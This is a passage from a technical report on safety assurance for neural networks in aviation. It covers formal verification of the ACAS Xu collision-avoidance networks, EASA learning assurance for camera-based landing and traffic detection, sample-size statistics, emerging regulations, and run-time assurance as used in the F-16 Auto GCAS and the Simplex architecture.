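The program never had to try the on and off cases separately. In larger networks it does so only for units it has already corrected several times. It also keeps narrowing the range of values each unit can take, and a unit whose input can only be positive must be on. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about a tenth of the units into cases was often enough to settle all the others this way.

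The problem is NP-complete, so in the worst case the running time of every known method can still grow exponentially with the size of the network. On eight simple test questions with a four-hour limit, Reluplex answered all eight, while the best of five general-purpose solvers answered three.

### Ten properties and their results

One of the ten properties is that the network never reports "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the drone. As an input region, this means:

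- a distance of 1,500 to 1,800 feet
- a direction within 0.06 radians, or about 3.4 degrees, of straight ahead
- a relative heading of at least 3.10 radians, where π radians would be exactly opposite
- a drone speed of at least 980 feet per second
- an intruder speed of at least 960 feet per second.

In these networks the lowest score marks the best advisory. The output condition is that "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score.

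The table gives the results for all ten properties. The hours are the total computing time for the checks that finished.

| Property | Proved | Counterexample | Timed out | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the "clear of conflict" score stays below a set limit | 41 networks | 0 | 4 | 109.6 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory | 1 | 35 | 0 | 23.0 |
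| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | 0 | 0 | 7.8 |
| 4. Intruder ahead, flying away more slowly than the drone: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 |
| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5.4 |
| 6. Intruder far enough away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50.1 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |
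| 8. Large vertical separation after weak left: "clear of conflict" or weak left | 0 | 1 | 0 | 11.1 |
| 9. Nearby intruder after weak right: strong left | 1 | 0 | 0 | 27.7 |
| 10. Far-away intruder: "clear of conflict" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5.5 |

Of the 171 checks, 130 ended in a proof, 36 in a counterexample and 5 in a time-out. Properties 5 to 10 each concern a single network. Property 7 is the only one that covers every distance, angle and speed in a network's range, and Reluplex could not prove or disprove it.

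The two properties with counterexamples failed for different reasons. For property 8, Reluplex found an input on which the network's output differed from the table's. Simulations had already shown this discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Property 2 failed because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so a drone that is already turning may continue to turn even when the intruder is far away. The developers judged this behaviour acceptable, which means the fault lay in the requirement. Formal proof can verify that a network meets a requirement, but people still have to validate the requirement itself.

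Property 3 is also a weaker guarantee than it seems. The proof rules out a false all-clear in the region it covers, but it doesn't show that the drone would avoid a collision. At the stated speeds, the aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so from 1,800 feet they would meet in less than a second. A strong turn would move the drone sideways by only about 20 feet in that time.

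### Rounding errors

A proof about a network normally assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. Reluplex itself uses floating-point arithmetic, which is rounded, because exact arithmetic would be far slower. It measures the accumulated error at intervals and repairs its equations if the error is too large. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that these steps increase confidence but don't guarantee a correct result.

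Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that the problem can occur in practice. They used small image-recognition networks and a verifier called MIPVerify, which checks whether any slight change to an image could alter its classification. They dimmed each image until the verifier could only just certify it, used the verifier to find the altered image closest to being misclassified, and then made tiny random changes to that image. In 82 of 320 cases, they found an image that the network misclassified although the verifier had ruled this out.

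The number of failures varied with the software and hardware that ran the network. One fast method of calculation on a graphics processor accounted for 32 of the 82 failures, and another method on the same processor for only 8. A proof therefore has to cover the arithmetic of the device on the aircraft, as well as the network's weights. Jia and Rinard say that a small safety margin does not guarantee a correct result either. They suggest networks that calculate in fixed steps, so that the verifier and the device get exactly the same result.

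Jia and Rinard did not test the ACAS Xu networks, and they deliberately searched for inputs very close to a decision boundary. Ordinary encounters would seldom produce inputs that close to one. Rounding is probably a smaller danger to this system than the choice of properties to prove, but it means the word "proved" in the results table needs a qualification.

### Collisions over a whole encounter

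All ten properties concern a single run of a network. In flight, the drone turns, the geometry changes, and a second later a network runs again, possibly a different one of the 45. Engineers call analyzing this whole cycle closed-loop verification.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, carried out such an analysis under very favourable assumptions. The sensors were perfect, the drone obeyed every advisory immediately, and the intruder flew straight at a constant speed. A collision meant that the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation.

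The researchers worked backwards from the collisions. For each possible collision, they calculated where the aircraft could have been one second earlier and kept only the states in which the networks would have given the advisory that led there. They repeated this until no earlier state remained or they reached a starting point outside the system's range of about 10 nautical miles. To make the number of states finite, they rounded positions, speeds and headings before running the networks. If this rounded system led to a collision, they replayed the encounter on the original networks.

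The search began with 1,267,200 groups of collision states and usually found a real failure within a minute. In one case, the networks advised a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but the drone was too slow to get out of the way. In another, the drone was already moving clear of a fast intruder approaching from behind, but the system turned it back into the intruder's path.

Random simulation would have missed many of these cases. Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million encounters, the number researchers had used to evaluate the original networks. A batch contained an average of 17 collisions when both aircraft were at the same altitude, but only 0.07, or about one collision in 21 million encounters, when their vertical separation was shrinking over time.

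Some of these speed combinations may be very rare in real traffic, so the findings do not give a collision rate. But the tail-chase case shows a weakness in judging the system by that rate, because a system can prevent far more collisions than it causes and still steer a particular drone into one.

Bak and Tran did prove that the rounded system never led to a collision in a narrower operating domain, with the drone flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes. At 964 feet per second, they found a collision with the original networks. The proof applies only to aircraft whose systems round their inputs in the same way.

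### Safety nets

A safety net keeps the network but stores the table's answer wherever the two disagree. Before running the network, the system checks whether the current input is in the stored part of the table and, if so, uses the table's answer instead of the network's. Engineers find the disagreements before flight, whereas a run-time monitor watches for danger during flight.

In the 2021 version, which Christensen and colleagues describe, the developers fixed both aircraft's speeds, considered only encounters with no vertical separation, and divided the remaining inputs into 304,000 boxes. For each box, they tried to prove that every advisory the network could give was consistent with the table. They ran a fast approximate verifier first, then used Reluplex and another exact solver on the boxes it could not settle. Any box without a proof went into the safety net.

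Christensen and colleagues use a simpler check. They run the network at every point on the table's grid and store each point where it chooses the wrong advisory. They tested the check on two open-source systems based on early ACAS X prototypes, one that advises turns and one that advises climbs and descents.

| | Turns | Climbs and descents |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points in all | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
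| Points where the network alone is correct | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Combined size | About 5 megabytes | About 234 megabytes |

Both systems would fit on a current flight-management computer with 512 megabytes of memory. On a desktop processor, they needed less than a tenth of a millisecond to produce each advisory, and they have one second to produce it. The network's accuracy affects only the size of the stored table, so even a poor network would give the right advisory at every grid point. Developers usually hold back some data to test how well a network performs on unfamiliar inputs, but here they train on the whole table because they want the network to memorise it.

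The guarantee has limits. Between grid points, the system uses the nearest point, whereas the 2021 method proved agreement throughout a box. The test systems are also much simpler than full ACAS Xu. The turning system fixes both speeds at 200 feet per second, and each of its networks covers 53,792 grid points. Christensen and colleagues estimate that the full system would need about 1.2 billion.

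They also store only the winning advisory and discard the scores. The ACAS Xu design that Julian and colleagues describe uses those scores in flight. It averages them over several possible positions when sensor readings are uncertain, and combines them when there is more than one intruder. A system without scores would need another way to do both.

More fundamentally, a "correct" answer here is one that matches the table, so a safety net would remove collisions caused by the network copying the table badly but not those caused by the table itself. Bak and Tran suggest that the drone that turned too late might have needed a system with a longer range, and a perfect copy of a table with the same range could fail in the same way.

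### The reach of current verifiers

Researchers have improved considerably on Reluplex since 2017, and they compare their tools each year in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part, on 16 regular and 9 extended sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) covers the latest round, held in Lisbon. The organisers ran every tool on standard hardware to compare speed and the ability to handle larger problems.

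Tools that are surer to reach an answer still scale less well. A complete verifier eventually finds either a proof or a counterexample, unless rounding errors lead to a wrong answer, but it may take impractically long. An incomplete verifier uses approximations to run faster, but sometimes can't reach an answer. In a small experiment by Jia and Rinard, an incomplete verifier called CROWN certified 29 of 32 images of handwritten digits that the complete verifier MIPVerify had certified. CROWN certified none of the dimmed versions, for which MIPVerify had given unreliable guarantees. Christensen and colleagues cite a 2023 comparison of verifiers on aircraft collision avoidance, which found no tool that was both complete and able to scale.

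### What the proof depended on

The ACAS Xu work succeeded as far as it did because the problem was small, with five numerical inputs and 300 units in each network. Even at this size, the number of inputs mattered a great deal. With both speeds fixed, Bak and Tran proved the rounded system safe in about a minute, after checking 38,400 groups of collision states. When they let the speeds vary across their full ranges, the number of groups rose to more than a million, even with a coarser grid of positions, and they found counterexamples instead of a proof.

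The researchers also had a table with a reference answer for every state on the grid. The table came from a stated model of how aircraft move and how bad each outcome is, so a computer could count the states where the network's output differed from the table's. A safety net requires such a table. Closed-loop verification needs less, but it still needs equations for the aircraft's motion and a precise definition of a collision.

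Finally, engineers could write the properties as ranges of distance, angle and speed. Anyone proposing formal guarantees for general-purpose AI has to find an equivalent for harms that can't be expressed in physical measurements. Even for ACAS Xu, which involves so few quantities, the developers wrote one property that 35 of 36 networks violated, then decided it had not been needed.

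## Learned vision for landing and traffic detection: assurance when the specification is data

Each ACAS Xu network takes five numbers as input, and a table gives the right answer for every point on a grid of possible inputs. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels contains 786,432 numbers, and nobody can write a table or an equation that finds the runway in every such image. Engineers instead collect images in which people have marked the runway and train a network until it reproduces the marks. The marked images specify much of what the network should do, as written requirements do for ordinary software.

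Daedalean, a Swiss avionics company, has worked with both EASA and the FAA on how to approve functions of this kind. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes the company's landing system, which uses a single forward-looking camera to guide small aircraft onto hard-surface runways by day and in visual conditions. One neural network finds runways in the image, and a second extracts the chosen runway's geometry from an enlarged crop. Ordinary software converts the geometry into the aircraft's position relative to the runway, smooths successive estimates, and calculates how far the aircraft is from the correct descent path.

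The system could assist a pilot or guide a fully autonomous landing. Balduzzi and colleagues cite EASA's figure that 41% of accidents to small non-commercial aeroplanes happen during landing. A camera also keeps working when someone jams satellite navigation.

*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes a related Daedalean system that searches camera images for other aircraft. Unlike the TCAS equipment on airliners, it can find aircraft that carry no transponder. EASA and Daedalean carried out the study in 2020 and 2021, after a first joint study of landing guidance.

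### Why DO-178C does not fit

A neural network cannot meet DO-178C's traceability rule, because no single piece of code implements a requirement such as "find the runway in light haze". Millions of weights produce the answer together, and changing one may affect the output for every image. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, list this as one of several ways learned functions break the assumptions of existing standards.

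Structural coverage also loses most of its value. A network runs on a fairly short routine of multiplications and additions, and the computer executes nearly all of it for every image. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that a single test case can therefore achieve 100% coverage. A network that mistakes a straight road for a runway can run on the same code and pass the same coverage tests as one that doesn't, because they differ only in their weights.

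DO-178C can still be used to show that the aircraft's computer does the arithmetic correctly, but not that the weights encode the right function. To address this, EASA's first guidance, quoted in Aviation Today (2021), shifted assurance towards the data and the learning, an approach EASA calls learning assurance. EASA defines this as requiring an applicant to show with adequate confidence that it has found and corrected the errors in the learning process, so that the learned part meets its requirements, copes with unfamiliar data and withstands disturbances.

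### From requirements to a trained network

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V that descends from requirements for the whole aircraft to requirements for each component, then climbs back through verification. In 2020, the first EASA and Daedalean study added a second V for the learned part, making a W. ARP4754 still governs the system requirements at the beginning and their verification at the end.

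**Requirements.** Engineers decide what the learned part must do, how accurately, and in what operating domain. Cima and colleagues give these limits, among others, for traffic detection:

| Condition | Limit |
|---|---|
| Weather | Daytime visual conditions |
| Time | One hour after sunrise to one hour before sunset |
| Airspace | Classes D to G |
| Height above ground | 300 feet to at least 15,000 feet |
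| Aircraft's own attitude | Pitch up to 30 degrees either way, roll up to 60 degrees |
| Minimum detection distance | 10 metres |

Such a list leaves out many things that change an image, such as snow on the ground or dirt on the lens. Balduzzi and colleagues suggest adding measurements of the image itself, including brightness and contrast. Engineers can also run algorithms over large collections of unlabelled images to find patterns that nobody thought to list. The resulting description may cover the domain more fully, but it will be harder for people to interpret.

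**Data management.** The team collects images from the operating domain and labels them with the correct answers. It then divides them into a training set for adjusting the network's weights, a validation set for choosing between candidate networks, and a test set for measuring the chosen network's performance. The labels must be accurate, and the images must represent the conditions in which the system will operate. Balduzzi and colleagues plotted their training and validation images against the aircraft's position and calculated how much of the required range the images covered.

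Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that, for traceability, EASA wants records that connect the delivered network to its training runs, the prepared data and the original recordings. With these records, an investigator can look for the source of a strange error in the data, although no one can trace it to a line of code.

**Learning process management.** Before training, the team decides on its error measures, the types of network it will try, the rule for choosing between them, and the software and hardware it will use. If it chose the error measures after seeing the results, it could pick ones that make a poor network look good.

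A network can overfit, meaning that it memorises its training images but does badly on new ones. If its error is much higher on the validation images than on the training images, it may have overfitted. The team may then change the design and train again, but the validation results influence each change, so the validation images gradually stop being an independent check.

In learning process verification, the team measures the chosen network on the test set and passes its failures to the safety assessment. Balduzzi and colleagues also blurred small squares of the runway images to see how sensitive the network was to each part of the image.

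A saliency map presents similar information visually, by highlighting the pixels that most influenced an output. Cima and colleagues describe a classifier trained to distinguish huskies from wolves. A saliency map showed that it relied on snow in the background. A landing network could have the same fault if, for example, every runway in its training data had a grass border.

These maps can mislead too. Adebayo and colleagues compared maps for trained networks with maps for networks with randomised weights. Some popular methods gave much the same map for both, so those maps could not have explained what the trained network had learned. Cima and colleagues warn that an attractive explanation can create false confidence.

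### From the trained network to the aircraft

**Model implementation.** Teams train networks on powerful computers but run them on small avionics units. To make a network fit, engineers may store its weights with fewer digits (quantisation) or remove connections that contribute little (pruning). Either can change the output, and Jia and Rinard's experiments showed that even rounding can change a network's classification of an input near a decision boundary.

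**Inference model verification and integration.** Engineers repeat the accuracy tests on the network in its final form, measure its running time and memory use, and test it with the ordinary software around it. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA requires an impact analysis if the hardware or software platform changes later, and the earlier approval does not automatically carry over.

**Independent data and learning verification** goes back to the data to check that the team used each set correctly and that the images covered the operating domain. It would reveal, for instance, that test images had leaked into the training set. Verification against the original system requirements then completes the W.

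Daedalean flew the landing system in Florida on 31 March 2021, with FAA researchers present. The aircraft made two flights and eighteen approaches, some designed to test robustness. Balduzzi and colleagues report that the system performed well and that they understood its failures. This was the developer's own assessment of a system still in its design phase. The flights showed that the pieces worked together, but eighteen approaches are too few to estimate the failure rate precisely. Even if all eighteen had been flawless, the true rate could have been as high as 15%, at 95% confidence.

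### How many images a claim needs

Suppose that a test set contains n images, drawn independently from the conditions in which the aircraft will fly, and that the team has not used them to build or choose the network. The network gets some fraction of them wrong. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits how far this fraction is likely to be from the true error rate. The probability that the two differ by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2nε²). If δ is the largest acceptable value of that probability, then

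n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

With δ set at one in a million, the formula gives these numbers:

| Tolerance ε | Independent images needed |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | About 73,000 |
| 0.001 | About 7.3 million |
| 0.0001 | About 725 million |

Raising the confidence level takes relatively few extra images. Reducing δ to one in a billion raises the first figure only to about 107,000. Comparing 100 finished networks on the same test set, and keeping the guarantee for whichever one the team picks, takes about 96,000 images. A tolerance ten times smaller, however, needs a hundred times as many images.

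Hoeffding's inequality requires more images than necessary when errors are very rare. If a network made no mistakes on about 138,000 independent images, rather than 725 million, the team could claim an error rate below one in 10,000 with the same confidence. But this calculation fails if the network makes even one mistake, and vision networks do make mistakes.

The guarantee also applies to the average error. Suppose low sun on a wet runway accounts for 0.5% of images, and the network fails on every one of them. These failures add half a percentage point to the overall error rate, which is within a tolerance of 0.01, but a pilot landing in those conditions would get useless guidance. Engineers therefore have to check which conditions the data covers and test the difficult ones separately, as well as count images.

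Balduzzi and colleagues present a more general guarantee that compares the error on new data with the error on the training set. The tolerance depends on the type of network as well as the number of images, because a network flexible enough to memorise its training data can score very well on it and still do poorly on new data. They acknowledge that generalisation, or performance on data outside the training set, is a complex topic for neural networks.

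EASA asks applicants for quantified limits on this gap, but how to produce them has been a research question. Its Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP) project studied methods and tools for generalisation, data completeness and representativeness, and robustness. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that MLEAP was also assessing whether it was feasible to use the available verification tools.

### Why video frames are not independent samples

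A camera can record 725 million frames fairly quickly, but they would not be independent samples, because successive frames show almost the same scene. A shadow across the runway that causes an error in one frame will probably cause one in the next.

A 90-second approach recorded at ten frames a second gives 900 images. If errors typically persist for three seconds, those images amount to roughly 30 independent samples, and collecting 73,000 such samples would take about 2,400 approaches. Faded paint could mislead the network throughout every approach to one runway, so a thousand approaches there might add little information beyond the first. A representative test set therefore needs many runways, seasons and kinds of weather.

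Balduzzi and colleagues measured the autocorrelation time of the landing network's errors, which is roughly how long one error helps predict later ones. The safety assessment needs this figure for the flight as well as the test set, because an error that lasts one frame is much easier to remove than one that lasts ten seconds.

### Reaching a target for the whole system

Even a very good network makes too many errors to be used alone. If it processed one image a second and got one in 10,000 wrong, it would make a mistake about every 2 hours and 47 minutes. Designers therefore add components that catch the network's errors or limit their effects.

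The first of these combines successive frames. In the traffic-detection system, a new detection starts a tentative track, which the system reports only after detections in later frames confirm it. If later frames contain no trace of the object, the tracker deletes the track. The tracker can also fill short gaps by predicting where a known aircraft has moved.

If false detections occurred independently in 1% of frames, the chance of one in each of three consecutive frames would be about one in a million. But a mark on the lens could cause the same false detection in every frame. Butler and Finelli's objection to voting between versions of a program applies here too. Although learned trackers exist, Daedalean chose ordinary software for the tracker to make the safety analysis easier.

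An out-of-distribution monitor checks whether an image resembles the data for which the team has evidence. If it does not, the system can mark the network's output as invalid. The monitor is fallible, and Balduzzi and colleagues include its error rates in their assessment. Even when the monitor correctly accepts an image as ordinary, the network may still be wrong, as in the case of the road that looks like a runway.

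Other sensors provide a more independent check. Cima and colleagues intend the camera to supplement an existing detect-and-avoid system, which merges its tracks with those from TCAS. On a pilot's display, the camera's targets would have different symbols from TCAS targets, with small pictures to help the crew find the other aircraft. For landing, satellite navigation could provide the check. Fog can blind the camera and jamming can block the satellite signal, but neither affects both.

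A simplified calculation shows how a design might reach one dangerous landing in a million. Suppose the network gives persistently wrong guidance on one approach in 1,000, the monitor misses one in ten of these cases, and a comparison with satellite position misses one in 100 of the cases the monitor missed. Multiplying the three rates gives one in a million. By the 3/n rule, a team could test the first rate with about 3,000 failure-free approaches, which is demanding but possible. However, the multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent, and they may not be, because the monitor examines the same image that led to the network's error.

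Balduzzi and colleagues used fault trees to study two dangerous outcomes during landing, in which the system loses its guidance or gives wrong guidance without alerting the user. This fits the learned function into the ordinary safety assessment. But EASA does not allow a developer to assure the learned component less rigorously merely because other components surround it. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the component must meet the full assurance level assigned to it.

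### European rules

EASA (2026), in a paper for a regulators' conference, sorts AI in aviation into four levels by the role left to people.

| Level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers or analyses information with no link to decisions |
| 1 | Assists a person |
| 2 | Decides or acts under human oversight |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time |

A network that runs a landing display for a pilot is Level 1. If the same network guided an autonomous landing, it would presumably be Level 3, and it would need much stronger evidence because no pilot could reject a bad output.

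EASA has developed its expectations through a series of concept papers. Issue 02, from March 2024, covers machine learning at Levels 1 and 2. EASA describes it as usable objectives rather than definitive guidance, but has applied its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements for a particular design. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA would initially accept only networks trained offline by supervised learning (from examples with correct answers), and would not accept any at development assurance level A or B.

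Proposed Issue 03, published on 3 June 2026, adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, and symbolic AI, which works from explicit rules or knowledge. It also covers Level 3, including operations in which the responsible person is remote or absent. EASA (2026) took comments until 12 August.

Formal rules are developing more slowly. On 10 November 2025 EASA published NPA 2025-07, a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. It contains general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics in systems that assist people or cooperate with them. The comment period closed in March 2026, and AVweb reported in September that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will adapt the general standards to particular parts of aviation.

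EASA's first approval of a learned airborne function also seems to have been delayed. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025. Guillaume Soudain, EASA's AI programme manager, later estimated that an AI-based traffic-detection system might be certified early in 2026, according to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*. EASA's September 2026 account of its recent AI work lists guidance, research and proposed rules, but no certified system. The approval may therefore still be pending, although the account may have left it out.

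### The joint standard and the American approach

ED-324, which SAE International will publish as ARP6983, is the industry standard meant to do for machine learning what DO-178C does for software. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first version will cover only networks trained by supervised learning and frozen in service, at level C or below. One round of voting produced about 1,800 comments, and the committee was then aiming to publish in June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's page, still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December. A study of how reinforcement learning might fit is due in mid-2027.

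The level C limit excludes the most critical functions on airliners. It may matter less for the lightest aircraft, for which the FAA typically asks for no more than level C.

American regulators have started from individual projects. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance, as Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise it, says applicants should use existing methods unless these are clearly insufficient, and should begin with low-criticality functions. It gives priority to "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, over "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. It also warns against treating AI as a person and leaves responsibility with the people who design it.

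One early project was a Collins Aerospace function that recommends a cruising altitude, using a small neural network in place of a calculation that takes a lot of computing power. The function is level D, and the pilot can ignore its advice. Collins described the network's operating domain, training data and test results, and the FAA agreed on a way to show that the function complies. This task has an advantage over finding runways because the older calculation can presumably supply the right answers, as the score table did for ACAS Xu.

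The FAA objects that ED-324 concentrates too much on how a developer builds a network and too little on the finished product. It wants evidence about the deployed model, including its expected error, its sensitivity to small input changes, its behaviour outside the operating domain and the completeness of the data. The sample-size calculation supports the FAA's position to some extent, because it holds however the developer trained the network. But the same calculation shows that testing the finished network cannot come close to demonstrating a rate of one failure in a billion hours. Evidence about the development process will probably have to supply part of what testing cannot, as it does for ordinary software, but learned functions do not yet have a service record comparable to that software's.

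*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a research report the FAA released in June 2026, suggests that existing processes will not be enough. It covers work from 2021 to 2024 and recommends new standards and certification processes specifically for AI. It also calls for more research on real-time monitoring and on how people and AI work together.

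### What the evidence requires of the network

A test result applies only to the weights that were tested. If engineers retrain the landing network to handle snow, its performance on dry runways may change, so they must measure it again. If a network kept learning in flight, its test results would no longer apply after the first update.

The network also has a single task, and its error is the distance between the estimated position and the true one. Engineers can measure that error, decide how much of it a safe landing allows, and design a filter, a monitor and a comparison with satellite navigation around it.

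Learning assurance also depends on an operating domain that people can describe and sample. For landing, the main conditions are physical: runways, weather, light, and the aircraft's position and attitude. But a written list cannot capture everything in an image, and new conditions can appear after approval. The statistical guarantee holds only for the mix of conditions that the test data represent.

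Every test image needs a correct answer. People can mark a runway or another aircraft, and instruments can measure the camera's position, but both methods produce errors. If one answer in 1,000 is wrong, the test cannot establish that the network errs less than once in 10,000 images, however many images the team collects.

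## An automatic system that overrides the pilot: safety by run-time monitoring

In run-time assurance, designers assume that a complex function will sometimes be wrong, so they add a simple, trusted monitor that takes over before the aircraft leaves a safe region. The complex function may be a neural network, but in the best-known example it is a human pilot. Learning assurance, by contrast, is an attempt to show that a network is reliable enough to use.

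The US Air Force has used the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on F-16 fighters since late 2014. The system is meant to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which an undamaged aircraft hits the ground, often because the pilot is unconscious, disoriented or overloaded. The Air Force lost 24 people in 34 such F-16 accidents between 1992 and 2004, according to Fabara (2012).

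### From terrain map to pull-up

Auto GCAS uses a digital map of the terrain, the aircraft's position and motion, and a model of how the aircraft performs. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe how it works:

1. The computer repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it started a recovery now.
2. It compares this path with the terrain, plus a safety buffer. While the path stays clear, the pilot keeps control, however steep the dive.
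3. When the path meets the buffered terrain, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, or five times the force of gravity.
4. Once the aircraft is on course to clear the terrain, the system returns control to the pilot, who can also interrupt the recovery at any point.

In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn of nearly 9 g. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

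### A simplified trigger height

Suppose an aircraft has its wings level and is losing height at 100 metres per second. A 5 g pull-up gives a net upward acceleration of roughly 4 g, or 39.24 m/s², because 1 g only offsets gravity. If v is the rate of descent and a is the net acceleration, the height lost in the pull-up is

v² / (2a) = 100² / (2 × 39.24) ≈ 127 metres

If the sensors, computer and controls take half a second to respond, the aircraft falls another 50 metres before the manoeuvre starts. The system must therefore act at a height of at least about 177 metres, plus a margin for errors in the map, the measured position and the predicted manoeuvre.

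Doubling the rate of descent quadruples the height needed for the pull-up, to about 510 metres. The student over Arizona was falling at an average of more than 270 metres per second, and pulling up from that rate would take over 900 metres. These figures are based on constant, vertical acceleration, but a real aircraft follows a curved path and may have to roll upright first.

The margin can't be too large either, because a system that acts too early interrupts pilots who are flying low on purpose. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and speeds, and began a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. From the results, the developers set a limit on how early the system should act, which was 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. An activation within that limit isn't counted as a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up. In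 the example above, the aircraft descends 150 metres in 1.5 seconds, so the recovery should start between about 327 and 177 metres.

### Saves and false alarms

The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) helped develop the system. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives the manufacturer's count of 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Both totals are undated, and the higher one is probably more recent.

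Calling a recovery a save means judging what would have happened without the system, but some cases leave little doubt. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that in the first, the system recovered an F-16 from a steep strafing dive just over 500 feet above the ground. In two others, the pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped to complete it. The Air Force Safety Center, quoted by Futurism, concluded that they would have acted too late on their own.

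The system's failure rate is harder to establish. AFRL says the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths from controlled flight into terrain, but a count of saves cannot confirm this because it omits the crashes the system did not prevent. Lockheed Martin's account also gives no number for nuisance activations, which pilots call false fly-ups. During development, one pilot told researchers that a single false fly-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

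This concern shaped the requirements, which Hobbs and colleagues list in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Pilots can give up some protection by switching the system off or choosing a mode with smaller buffers for low flying. The system also does not act during landing or aerial refuelling, if the aircraft is flying too slowly or at too high an angle to the airflow, or if equipment it relies on has failed. An aircraft could crash in any of these conditions even if Auto GCAS worked as designed.

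Other forces are still adopting Auto GCAS. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reported in September 2026 that the US Navy would begin fitting it to two more types of aircraft.

### The Simplex architecture

Auto GCAS is an example of the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed for upgrading control systems safely while they run. The architecture has an untrusted controller that normally operates the system, a trusted recovery controller, and a switch between them. The switch must act while recovery is still possible.

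Let x be the state of the system, such as an aircraft's height and rate of descent, and let A be the set of allowed states, here those above the ground. Let φ(t; x) be the state t seconds after the recovery controller takes over in state x. The recoverable set is

R = {x : φ(t; x) is in A for all t ≥ 0}

In the simplified pull-up, without a delay or margin, a descending aircraft is in R if its height is at least v²/(2a). An aircraft 100 metres up and falling at 100 metres per second is still in A, because it has not hit the ground. But it is outside R, because it needs 127 metres to pull up.

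At each step, the untrusted controller proposes a command u, and a model F predicts the next state. The switch then follows this rule:

- If F(x, u) is in R, apply u.
- Otherwise, apply the recovery controller's command.

A system that starts in R will then stay in R. If the switch accepts the proposed command, it has checked that the next state is in R. If it rejects the command, the recovery controller keeps the state in R by definition. The argument doesn't depend on how the untrusted controller works, so it applies to a pilot, a neural network or a program that issues random commands.

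It does depend on the model, and real aircraft deviate from their models, so designers shrink R by a buffer or predict a range of possible paths. A computer can simulate only a limited period of a recovery, so it can check that the aircraft ends that period in a state known to be safe, such as circling clear of the terrain.

Some designs replace the sudden switch with a filter, which applies the safe command closest to the one proposed. Hobbs and colleagues describe the Robotarium, a laboratory where anyone can submit code to drive a group of small robots. Its operators treat the code as a black box and use such a filter to stop the robots from colliding. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) develops a design in which the recovery controller is also untrusted. The monitor checks each recovery plan before relying on it. If the controller cannot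 produce a new safe plan, the system follows the last one that passed.

### What ASTM F3269 requires

The standards organisation ASTM has turned this design into an aviation standard, written mainly for drones. F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), calls the untrusted part the complex function and places four trusted parts around it.

| Part | Main requirements |
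|---|---|
| Input manager | Check that data are valid and consistent, and report their accuracy and delay |
| Safety monitor | Watch continuously for signs that the aircraft will leave its safe state, and select a suitable recovery |
| Switch | Obey only the monitor, and pass on commands from exactly one source at all times |
| Recovery function | Use only checked data, have a command ready when selected, and keep the aircraft within its set bounds |

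The designer must also work out where the protection applies. It covers only the states in which some monitor can detect trouble and from which some recovery function can keep the aircraft safe, and the designer must ensure that nobody relies on it elsewhere. The designer must then measure every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery, including the half second that used up 50 metres in the example.

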